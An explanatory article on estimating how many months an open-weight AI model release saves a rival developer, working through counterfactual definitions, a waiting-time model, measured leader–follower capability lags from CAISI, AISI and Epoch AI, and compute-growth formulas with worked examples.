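# How to estimate the months an open AI release saves a rival developer

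## What does it mean to say that a release saved a rival some months?

Most American AI laboratories keep their strongest models on private servers and sell access through an app or an API (a connection through which other software sends requests). Other developers, including most of the leading Chinese ones, publish their models' weights, which is called an open-weight release. The weights are the billions or trillions of numbers that an algorithm adjusts during training, and they encode much of what the model has learned, as Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains. Anyone with enough hardware can download a model released this way, run it privately and modify it. The developer cannot take the model back, because it can no longer see or influence what happens to the copies. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026)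 treats this as the main difference between open and closed models.

Some of the people who download the model work for rival developers. A rival developer is a laboratory, or all the laboratories of a rival state, that wants the same capability. Without the release, it might have to train its own model. That takes training compute, the arithmetic operations used in training, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). The largest training runs occupy thousands of specialised chips. With the released weights, the rival can start from the finished model instead. It can also use distillation, which Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes as training a less capable model on the outputs of a stronger one.

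A release may help the rival get there sooner, and people in Washington care how much sooner. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly Donald Trump's AI czar, who put the American lead over China at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead. Yet when Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. If a lead of a few months allows companies to be cautious, the effect of a release that saves a rival four months is worth estimating.

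Researchers already have a word for the general idea. The *marginal risk* of an open release, in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), is the extent to which it counterfactually increases risk to society, over and above the risk that exists without it. Months saved is the same comparison with a calendar in place of a risk scale:

months saved = T(without) − T(with)

T(with) is the date the rival reached a stated capability, given the release. T(without) is the date it would have reached that capability if the release had not happened and everything else had stayed the same. The time saved is T(without) minus T(with). Suppose a rival matches a leading model in March after building on published weights, and would otherwise have matched it in August. The release saved it five months. If it would have matched the model in March anyway, the release saved it no time, even if its engineers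 used the weights heavily.

T(with) is hard to determine, and nobody can observe T(without) because it belongs to a history that did not happen. Every method of estimating months saved is therefore a way of guessing T(without).

### Five things to fix first

To say how many months a release saved a rival, an estimator must first specify the release, the rival, the capability, how reliably the rival must achieve it, and which other routes to it remain open. Each choice can change the result by months.

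The date of a release can be ambiguous. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 and opened hosted access to it on 16 July 2026, but published the weights eleven days later. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares this with GPT-2, whose largest version OpenAI published 264 days after announcing it. For GPT-2, counting from the announcement instead of from the publication of the weights moves the start date by almost nine months. The estimate also depends on what counts as the release, because imagining a history without a model's weights is a smaller change than imagining one without its technical report as well.

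"The rival" can be one laboratory or a country. *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), a brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that many Chinese laboratories first built on Llama, Meta's open-weight model, before China's best models stopped depending on American ones. Llama may have saved a small laboratory a great deal of time in that first period. For China, the relevant date is when its first laboratory reaches the capability, so if that laboratory did not need the release, the country saved no time. Commentators easily switch between rivals. *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, gives a single estimate of three to five months for "either the open-to-closed or American-to-Chinese" gap, even though open-weight and Chinese developers are often, but not always, the same companies.

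An estimate also needs to specify which capability it covers. Commey points out that a model may be an adequate substitute for finding software vulnerabilities but not for carrying out an intrusion unaided. Broad scores can hide such differences. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) cites an evaluation that placed Kimi K3 near two leading closed models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on a composite index, although results varied from task to task. A rival could therefore match the leading models on the index months before it matches them on the task that worries a government.

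An estimate of the months saved must also specify how often the model has to succeed. A system that writes a working exploit once in twenty attempts and one that does so nineteen times in twenty can both be said to have the capability, but getting from the first to the second may take a long stretch of engineering. Commey treats access as binary, so a rival either has an adequate substitute or does not, and the required reliability depends on what counts as "adequate". The test must also stay the same. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* reports that rewording an instruction without changing its meaning can alter both a model's score and its rank against others, enough to shift the date on which a rival seems to reach a given capability.

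Finally, the months saved depend on the rival's other routes to the same capability. A rival that cannot download a model may train its own, use another open model, buy access through intermediaries, steal the weights, or distil a hosted model. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, three Chinese laboratories, generated over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. This is the company's own account of its competitors, but if it is right, the three were already gaining capability from a closed model, and publishing the weights of a similar one would have saved them less time than a simple before-and-after comparison suggests. For Kimi K3, one has to decide whether the imagined world without open weights still includes the hosted version. If it does, rivals in that world can query the model and train on its answers.

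### The earliest of several routes

The rival needs only one route to work, so T(without) is the earliest date on which any of them would succeed. If its own training run would finish in fourteen months, distillation would succeed in nine, and another company's open model would arrive in six, then T(without) is six months away. Cutting the training run to eight months would not change T(without).

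Each date is uncertain, and Commey's paper has a simple method for handling that. He built it to study when withholding a dangerous model helps defenders more than attackers. He doesn't compute months saved, but the method is easy to extend to that. He assumes that the time T a given actor waits for an adequate substitute follows an exponential distribution. The chance that the actor is still waiting after t years is then e^(−λt), where λ is a rate per year, and the average wait is 1/λ years.

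Independent routes combine neatly under this assumption. The chance that no route has delivered by time t is the product of the separate chances, e^(−λ₁t) × e^(−λ₂t) × …, and multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. So the earliest arrival is itself exponential, with a rate equal to the sum:

λ = λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + …

For what he calls sophisticated adversaries, a class that takes in state agencies, organised criminals and well-funded competitors, Commey sets the total rate at 0.95 a year. The rival then has a little under an 8 per cent chance of obtaining a substitute in any given month, and its expected wait is 1/0.95 = 1.05 years, or about 12.6 months. A release that the rival can use at once reduces that wait to zero, and so saves 12.6 months on average. (The median is only 8.8 months, since a minority of very long waits pulls the average up.)

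An open release saves a rival more time if one of the rival's other routes closes. Suppose, for illustration, that the rate of 0.95 consists of 0.40 for the rival's own training, 0.30 for distillation and 0.25 for everything else. If hosted providers stopped distillation entirely, the rate would fall to 0.65 and the expected wait would rise to 18.5 months. The open release would then save about half a year more, even though the released model was the same.

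Now add a competitor. Suppose another developer is certain to publish an equally good model in four months, a third of a year. The rival waits until its other routes deliver or until the four months are up, whichever comes first, and the expected wait is

(1 − e^(−0.95/3)) / 0.95 = 0.286 years, about 3.4 months.

The rival has a 27 per cent chance of finding a substitute by some other route before the four months end, in which case it waits 1.9 months on average. Otherwise it waits the full four, so the average saving is 3.4 months. If the second model's arrival date is random and exponential with an average of four months, its rate is 3 a year. The combined rate for the second model and the other routes is then 3.95 a year, and the saving drops to 3.0 months.

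Commey's 0.95 already allows for releases by competitors, so the example has to mean a release beyond the usual ones. Taking the usual releases out of the rate would raise the answer towards four months, but never above it.

The rate of 0.95 a year is an assumption. Commey calls it illustrative and says nobody has measured how long sophisticated actors need to obtain a substitute. Multiplying out the ranges in his sensitivity tests gives rates from 0.105 to 3.6 a year. The table shows the saving at both ends of that range and at his baseline.

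| Rate per year | Months saved, no second open model | Months saved, equal open model certain after four months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | 114 | 3.9 |
| 0.95 | 12.6 | 3.4 |
| 3.6 | 3.3 | 2.3 |

Without a second open model, not knowing the rival's rate of progress makes the estimate nearly useless, since the release could have saved anywhere from three months to nine and a half years. A second model on the way narrows that range to between two and four months. When several developers publish comparable weights every few months, finding out when the next release was due may narrow the range more than a better estimate of the rival's own abilities would.

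Two of the model's assumptions are doubtful. It assumes exponential waiting times, so a rival that has been training for eleven months is no closer to finishing than one that started yesterday, which is not how real training runs behave. The formula for adding rates also treats the routes as independent, which rules out what Commey calls common shocks. For example, a chip shortage would slow both the rival's own training and its distillation, and would probably slow the other laboratory whose open model it was waiting for. When routes fail together, the alternatives protect the rival less than the sum of the rates implies, so the release saves it more time than the model estimates.

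### Downloading a model and being able to use it

A rival often cannot benefit on the day of release, although the discussion so far has assumed that it does. It needs enough hardware to run the model. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators (the specialised chips that run large models) for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, while the larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, also open-weight, runs on a single accelerator with 80 gigabytes of memory. The rival must also adapt the model to its own tools and purposes. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* argues that two deployers who start from equally capable base models can end up with applications of different quality because adaptation costs them different amounts.

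Commey includes a fixed lag, ℓ, between publication and effective use. The rival gains the capability when the lag ends or another route succeeds, whichever comes first. His baseline lag is zero, and he also tries values up to nine months. The expected saving becomes e^(−λℓ)/λ. At the baseline rate, a three-month lag cuts it from 12.6 months to 10.0, and a nine-month lag cuts it to 6.2. The saving falls by less than the length of the lag because some rivals would have succeeded by another route in the meantime.

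If the second open model also takes three months to put to work, the rival without the first release has to wait seven months before it can use the second, and the first release saves 2.7 months instead of 3.4. This lag may be only days for a large laboratory with spare chips, but a small laboratory may never manage to put the model to work.

### One release, or all of them?

In the example, open model A appears today and open model B appears in four months. Without A, the rival would lose 3.4 months, because it could use B instead. Without B, it would lose nothing, because it would already have A. Without either model, it would lose 12.6 months. That is 9.2 months more than the sum of the separate effects, and those 9.2 months can't be credited to either release alone.

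The separate effects of two releases can also add up to more than their joint effect. Suppose a route needs a training recipe and a dataset, and the rival could produce either in ten months, working on both at once. Two developers each publish one of them. If either release were missing, the rival would wait ten months. If both were missing, it would still wait ten months. The separate effects therefore add up to twenty months, while the joint effect is ten.

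Averaging over the orders in which the releases might have arrived, as the Shapley value in game theory does, makes the parts sum to the total. For A and B, this credits A with 8.0 months and B with 4.6. These are shares of credit, and they don't measure what would have happened without a release. A developer deciding whether to publish A needs the 3.4-month figure, while a government deciding whether to permit open releases at all needs the 12.6-month figure.

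The months saved by one release and the months saved by all releases together can support opposite conclusions about the same facts. In a crowded field, every developer can truthfully say that its own release saved rivals very little because another was coming, even though all the releases together may have saved them a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the parallel point that increments of risk that look acceptable one release at a time can compound into a large total.

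### A head start or a faster pace

Knowing that a release saved a rival four months at one milestone doesn't show how much time it will save at the next. The philosopher Toby Ord's essay *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* draws a distinction about humanity's long-run future that also applies fairly well to AI laboratories. An *advancement* moves a whole trajectory earlier by a fixed amount of time, while a *speed-up* compresses it by some factor, so that the gain keeps growing.

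Suppose a rival would have reached three successive milestones after 12, 24 and 36 months. An advancement of four months brings them to 8, 20 and 32. A speed-up by a factor of 1.5 brings them to 8, 16 and 24. The first milestone arrives at the same time in both cases, but by the third, the release has saved four months in one case and twelve in the other. The gain could also fade, with the rival reaching the milestones after 8, 22 and 36 months because it used up the borrowed model's advantage and then ran short of chips. The date of a single milestone is not enough to distinguish these three cases.

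Released weights seem more likely to give a rival a head start, since a model becomes outdated, while released methods seem more likely to raise its rate of progress, since it can reuse a good training technique in every later run. This is at most a tendency, because a strong open model can also generate training data for its successors.

Ord cautions that if an improvement was bound to come anyway, causing it now only brings it forward, so the effect is an advancement. This reduces the saving in many claims of lasting speed-up. Suppose a published method makes the rival 1.5 times as fast, and somebody else would have published the same method four months later. In those four months the rival does work that would have taken six months at its old pace, which puts it two months of work ahead. At the new pace, that work takes one month and ten days, so the rival reaches every milestone after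 the four months that much sooner.

### Time, money and compute

Anthropic's post on distillation says that it lets competitors acquire capabilities "in a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost". The two fractions may be very different. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes how the cost of training a model to a given performance falls as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

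If someone had published such a classifier in 2017, a rival ready to pay for its own training run would have saved $1,000 and perhaps a few days. A rival that could afford only $5 would have saved $5 and the four years it would otherwise have waited for training to become cheaper. A release can therefore save a poorer rival more time even though it saves that rival less money.

The compute that distillation saves is a separate calculation, and converting it into months requires knowing what was holding the rival back. If the rival had the chips but lacked the know-how, skipping a training run frees hardware but does little to make the model arrive sooner. If chips were the constraint, the rival can use the saved compute for its next model, so part of the saving appears later, at a milestone the estimator may not be tracking.

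## Does the measured gap between leader and rival give the answer?

Nobody can observe T(without), but several institutes measure and publish a related figure, the lag, which is how long ago the leader first had the capability that the rival has now. If Chinese models trail American ones by eight months, that figure doesn't measure how much open releases have helped China, and the way the institutes calculate it shows why.

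### From test scores to months

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that evaluates AI models. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model that was the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated so far. CAISI (2026) concluded that the model was about 8 months behind the best models available at the time.

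The calculation borrows from item response theory, which psychologists developed for marking exams. If a group of students answers a set of questions, the pattern of right and wrong answers reveals both how able each student is and how hard each question is. CAISI treats AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. Model i has an ability θᵢ, task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

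p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

In the formula CAISI used, a model succeeds half the time on a task whose difficulty equals the model's ability. CAISI fitted the formula to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It gave equal weight to five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a domain. Otherwise, a benchmark with hundreds of tasks would have far more influence on the result than one with thirty.

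CAISI reports the fitted abilities on a scale like chess ratings, where 200 extra points mean about three times the odds of solving a given task and 400 points mean ten times. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 ± 28. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released a day earlier, scored 1260 ± 28. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

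To convert this capability gap into time, CAISI plots each model's score against its release date and fits one straight line through the American frontier models and another through the Chinese ones. A model counts as frontier if it scores higher than every earlier model from its own country. The lag is the horizontal distance on this chart, so the next step is to find when American models scored near 800. GPT-5 scored near that level, and OpenAI released it in August 2025, about 8 months before DeepSeek V4 Pro came out.

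The margin of ±28 points changes the estimated lag by only about two weeks either way, because American models rose from roughly 800 to 1260 in eight and a half months, or about 54 points a month.

### Which tests?

DeepSeek's own results implied a much shorter lag. On the benchmarks in its technical report, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out roughly two months earlier. The difference comes from the choice of tests, and probably not from a faulty set-up, since CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on one of the public benchmarks, a set of graduate-level science questions. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on three high-school mathematics contests, scoring 96 or 97 per cent against 92 to 95. But it scored lower than Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private CAISI test in which the model rewrites a program in another programming language (44 per cent against 60), and on the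 semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles (46 against 63).

Tests on which every strong model scores above 90 per cent can't separate those models well, so a lag based on them tends to be too short. Developers may also tune their models to public benchmarks. CAISI committed to its suite before seeing results, which protects against picking tests that favor one side, but its suite is still one selection among many. Swapping one set of benchmarks for the other changed the lag by six months, about twelve times the statistical error.

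The same thing happened two months later with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Z.ai placed it between Claude Opus 4.7, which was then two months old, and Opus 4.8. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model's overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was six months old.

Other groups measure the lag differently. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-5 scores 150. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own cyber evaluations and, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, matches each open model to closed models with similar results. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses 17 benchmarks to measure how long open models took to reach thresholds that closed models had already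 crossed.

| Who measured | Follower and leader | Tests | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, US models | 16 benchmarks, some private | 8 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro, US models | DeepSeek's selection | 2 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, US models | all domains | 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, US models | cyber only | 4 |
| AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, closed models | cyber only | 4 to 7 |
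| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Chinese models, US models | Epoch's index | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | open models, closed models | Epoch's index | 4, or 6 on a stricter test |
| *How far behind are open models?* | open models, closed models | private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | open models, closed models | public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |

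The lags are longest on tests the developers could not see. Epoch AI says its figure may be too low for this reason, and because leading closed laboratories sometimes hold back their best models.

### Counting from which day?

Part of the spread in the table comes from release dates. For each day in its period, Epoch AI takes the best open model available and finds the last date on which the best closed model was no better. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index. The best closed model scored close to 150 until 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5. By this measure, Kimi K2.6 was five months behind on the day it came out.

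CAISI counted instead from the release of the model that DeepSeek had matched. A model exactly equal to GPT-5 that appeared in late April 2026 would be eight and a half months behind if the count starts at GPT-5's release, but five months behind if it starts at the release of the first clearly better model. Both counts are defensible, since the first starts when the leader reached that level and the second when it moved past it.

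The measured lag also depends on how ties are treated. Epoch AI's headline lag of four months for open models counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5 per cent of resampled versions of the data. Requiring a strictly higher score lengthens the lag to six months. The lenient rule can also make a poorly measured model look closer to the frontier, because a model with few test results has a wide margin of error and can tie with a closed model that scores well above it.

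The gap in points can also be converted into months. Open models trailed by 8 points on average, and Epoch AI found that the frontier had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, gaining 8 points takes about seven months. The estimate shrinks if the frontier rises faster. According to Globaia, which charts the same index, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November 2026. The best model in Epoch AI's May data, GPT-5.5 Pro, had scored 159 in April. If the frontier really gained 15 points in those seven months, gaining 8 points takes less than four. The two scores may not be strictly comparable, though, because Epoch AI refits the index as new results come in.

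A rival that releases models infrequently has a longer measured lag. Suppose it is always five months behind in private and publishes a model every six months, while the leader publishes continuously. Its measured lag is five months on release day and grows to eleven just before the next release, for an average of eight. If the rival starts publishing every two months, the average falls to six, although its private lag is still five. A pause in the leader's releases shortens the measured lag, because under Epoch AI's rule the lag stops growing once the rival has matched the leader's latest model.

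The largest gap in Epoch AI's comparison of China and the United States arose this way. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and no Chinese model surpassed it until May 2024, by which time the lag had reached 14 months. The lag then fell because it was no longer measured from GPT-4's release.

An analyst can date that 14-month gap in two ways. A backward-looking gap is dated to when the follower caught up, here May 2024, and measures how old the matched capability was. A forward-looking gap is dated to when the leader set the mark, here March 2023, and measures how long the follower then took to match it. *How far behind are open models?* uses the backward-looking version, so one of its data points shows a ten-month gap at the release of Kimi K2.5. According to the post, the model itself was less than ten months behind, but it closed a gap that had been open for that long.

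Forward-looking gaps are biased downwards for recent models. If a closed model set a mark three months ago, the chart can include its gap only if an open model has already matched it, so that gap is at most three months. The chart therefore omits slower catch-ups to recent models, and a line through the points will tend to slope towards zero.

This may have contributed to a forecast by Doubleword, a company that wrote about how long open models took to match each new level of the closed frontier. Its *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) extrapolated the shrinking gap on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several benchmarks, to zero on that date. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put one of the strongest open models 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed ones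 on the same index.

### Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro and the 93 days

Estimates of how far a single model trails the frontier can differ widely, as they do for Moonshot's Kimi K3. When Moonshot announced K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that it outranked Claude Opus 4.8, which had been at the frontier "just weeks ago", in a ranking based on users' votes. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored K3 at 57, third behind Claude Fable 5 at 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 59. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted 35 benchmarks in Moonshot's own published results, with K3 beating Opus 4.8 on 30 and Fable 5 on 12. These results suggest a lag of weeks.

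A week after the announcement, the British and American institutes published a joint test of Kimi K3's hacking skills. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the most recent frontier models. Artificial Analysis then revised its index, and the newsletter The Code reported that K3 scored 44 and Fable 5 scored 50 on the new version. The gap had doubled from three points to six because the tests had changed.

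Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in late October, and Moonshot published its weights in early November. The Chinese technology site IT Home reprinted Moonshot's results in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2 and just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, it scored 74.7 to Astra's 100. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that leading American models had averaged 76.2 per cent on ExploitBench in the institutes' July tests. If Moonshot ran ExploitBench as the institutes did, K3.1 Pro was at least three months behind the leading American models on building exploits and roughly level with them on command-line work.

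EconoTimes also reported that K3.1 Pro had matched a proprietary American model "within 93 days". It attributed its ranking of open models to a "Progress Index v1", launched in late October, but didn't say who compiles the index or which American model Kimi had matched. Counting back 93 days gives 22 July from the announcement, or 3 August from the publication of the weights. The article also said that Amazon's Ergo reached the benchmark level of Claude Fable 5 after 177 days. Fable 5 had led the Artificial Analysis index since 9 June, and 177 days after that is 3 December, the day before the article appeared. The index therefore seems to count from the release of the matched model, as CAISI did with GPT-5. Until the compilers name the model Kimi matched and the tests they used, the 93 days are weaker evidence than the institutes' figures.

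### A lag is half of a subtraction

Suppose all these problems were solved and everyone agreed that the rival is 8 months behind. Call L the date when the leader first reached the capability. Months saved is T(without) − T(with), and subtracting L from both dates changes nothing:

months saved = [T(without) − L] − [T(with) − L]

The second bracket is the measured lag. The first is the lag the rival would have had without the release, which nobody has measured. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, L is August 2025 and T(with) is April 2026, so the second bracket is 8 months, however much time the releases saved. If Chinese developers would have reached V4 Pro's level in April 2026 anyway, the first bracket is also 8 months and the releases they drew on saved them nothing. If they would have reached it in July 2026, the first bracket is 11 months and the releases saved them 3 months. If they would have reached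 it in December 2027, the first bracket is 28 months and the releases saved them 20 months.

A small lag can't show whether a rival borrowed heavily or is simply good at building models, because the lag already includes the effects of every past release, published papers, distillation, hired engineers and whatever chips the rival managed to buy. Lags also appear between companies that can't download each other's flagship models. *How far do open weights trail the frontier* charts how many months each OpenAI model was ahead of or behind Anthropic's, using the same arithmetic as for open models.

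The lag does estimate months saved in one case, when the leader's model was not openly released and the rival had to catch up without it. OpenAI never published GPT-5's weights. If it had done so on release day, a Chinese laboratory with enough chips could have had that level of capability in August 2025 instead of April 2026, an estimated saving of 8 months. In Commey's waiting-time model, an average wait of 8 months corresponds to a rate of 1.5 a year, compared with the 0.95 he assumed for sophisticated adversaries. This is a single observation, and a similar score on an index is a looser standard than an adequate substitute for a particular task.

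The estimate covers a single release and takes all the others as given. If the developer did publish the model's weights, the observed history includes the release, so the lag gives only T(with).

### When the lag changes after a release

If a rival was 8 months behind the leader before a release and 5 months behind afterwards, the release saved it 3 months only if the lag would otherwise have stayed at 8. The lag might also have shrunk because the leader held back its best model, the rival began publishing more often, new chips arrived, or another developer's release helped the rival.

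A constant lag is equally ambiguous. If a chip shortage would have pushed the rival from 8 months behind to 12, a release that kept it at 8 saved it 4 months, even though the measured lag didn't change. A release can also help the leader. If a newly published training method brings both companies to their next milestone 4 months early, the rival has gained 4 months but the lag is the same.

The measured gap can also mislead for open-weight models because the follower in the comparison is often the developer making the release. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1, and has grown since. R1 narrowed the gap on the day it came out because it was itself a strong open model, so that narrowing was DeepSeek's own achievement. Estimating R1's effect on other laboratories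 would require leaving DeepSeek out and measuring how far the others lag.

The lag has also moved in different directions on different trackers. AISI found that it narrowed on cyber tasks, from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months for the newest models. Epoch AI reported an average lag of three months for open models in October 2025, and its figure for early 2026 is four. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the best closed model's lead over the best open one grew from 0.5 per cent in August 2024 to 3.3 per cent in March 2026, on a leaderboard of users' votes. These findings don't contradict each other, because cyber skill may have spread faster than general ability. But an analyst could choose a series to support either the claim that a 2025 release helped rivals or the claim that it didn't.

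A change in lag is the strongest evidence when the analyst keeps the tests and the tie rule fixed, measures a rival other than the developer that made the release, and looks at the capability the released model had. The drop should also be larger than the swings caused by release schedules, which can be several months. Such a drop would be a good reason to suspect that the release helped, but its size would equal the months saved only if the rival's earlier pace predicts how it would have progressed without the release. This assumption underlies any before-and-after comparison. How fast a rival could have progressed alone depends heavily on its computing power.

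## How long would the rival have needed with its own computing power?

A model's capability depends mostly on how much compute its developer used to train it and how efficiently. Someone who knows how much compute a rival had, and how fast that amount was growing, can therefore calculate roughly when the rival would have reached a given capability by training its own model. This gives an estimate of T(without) for that route alone, and it doesn't rely on the measured lag.

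### From compute to a date

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Epoch AI, relates capability to compute with the formula

C = k ln F + b

C is a capability score that combines many benchmarks, and F is training compute in FLOP. The constant k sets how much capability extra compute adds, and b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. Because compute enters as a logarithm, every tenfold increase adds the same amount of capability. Better methods raise b, so a developer needs less compute for the same score. Researchers use *effective compute* to mean training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better methods. If a developer trains a model on 10²⁴ FLOP with methods three times as efficient as a baseline, its effective compute is 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

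The calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate the effective compute behind the released model, E*.
2. Estimate the effective compute the rival could put into a model on the day of the release, E₀.
3. Estimate g, the factor by which the rival's effective compute grows each year. This is the growth of its training compute multiplied by the growth of algorithmic efficiency.
4. Solve E₀ × g^t = E* for t, which gives t = ln(E*/E₀) / ln(g) years.

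Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an open-weight model released on 29 September 2025, took 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, according to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025). Suppose a rival had equally good methods on that day but only a twentieth of that compute. If its compute grows 5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3-fold, then g is 15 and t = ln(20)/ln(15) = 1.1 years, or 13.3 months, so the rival catches up in early November 2026. The release saved it 13.3 months if it could use the published weights at once and had no quicker route.

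### Converting a gain in compute into months

Many releases help a rival without giving it the whole capability. For example, the rival may copy a training technique or distil the released model. Such a release is worth m if it multiplies the rival's effective compute by m. When m is 3, the rival needs a third of the compute it would otherwise have needed.

With the release, the rival arrives when m × E₀ × g^t = E*, so

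T(with) = [ln(E*/E₀) − ln(m)] / ln(g)

Without it, the rival arrives at ln(E*/E₀) / ln(g). Subtracting one from the other and multiplying by 12 gives

months saved = 12 × ln(m) / ln(g)

E*/E₀ cancels out, so the estimate doesn't require knowing how far behind the rival was. The time saved depends only on the size of the gain and how fast the rival's effective compute was growing. A threefold gain saves the rival the time it would have taken to triple its effective compute by itself.

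At g = 15, a threefold gain saves 4.9 months. If efficiency grows sixfold a year instead of threefold, g is 30 and the saving falls to 3.9 months. If the rival can't get any more chips and efficiency grows threefold a year, g is 3 and the saving rises to 12 months.

An open release saves a rival more months if the rival is short of chips, because it would take longer to make the same gain alone. Export controls on chips, if they work, delay the rival, but they also increase the time that each open release saves it.

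The formula treats m as independent of the rival's chips, which isn't quite right. To distil a downloaded model, the rival has to generate billions of words of training data on chips it could have used elsewhere. When it queries a hosted model, the provider's chips do that work. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert calls distillation through an API a shortcut to more compute. So a rival with very few chips may get a smaller m from published weights than one with more chips would, which offsets some of the extra months.

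### How fast does training get cheaper?

Estimates of the yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency run from 3-fold to 60-fold, and the error bars are wider still.

Ho and colleagues first estimated k. They took three families of models, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, in each of which Meta had trained models of several sizes with the same recipe, and plotted capability against the logarithm of compute. The slope, k, averaged 0.168. They then used k to calculate b for other models, and found that b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The average slope comes from only twelve Llama models, and the result varies widely between families. LLaMA 2 alone gives a factor of 4 and LLaMA 3.1 alone gives 20. With statistical error included, the range runs from 1, which means no progress,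 to 50.

Aaron Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used a more direct method. For each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis index, he found the models that had reached that score with less compute than any earlier model, and measured how quickly that minimum compute fell between 2023 and 2025. The median rate was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted toward the scores he trusted most was about 60-fold. The rates for single scores ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in the comments that a method with such scattered results isn't reliable. He added that newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks, and that reasoning models do well partly because they use more compute when answering. Still, he agreed that 3-fold a year is too low for a follower. After weighing other evidence, Scher forecasts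 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares these studies with earlier ones, including a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues that found a 3-fold yearly gain in pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. The author's best guess is 10-fold a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50, and a warning that this guess could easily change. The table shows what each rate implies for a release worth a 3-fold gain.

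| Yearly gain in efficiency | Months saved, compute frozen | Months saved, compute doubling each year | Months saved, compute growing 5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (Ho and colleagues, 2024) | 12.0 | 7.4 | 4.9 |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues, 2025) | 7.4 | 5.3 | 3.9 |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI's essay) | 5.7 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| 20-fold (Scher's forecast) | 4.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| 60-fold (Scher's weighted average) | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.3 |

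The choice of estimate changes the answer by less than three months if the rival's compute grows quickly, but by almost nine months if its compute stays fixed.

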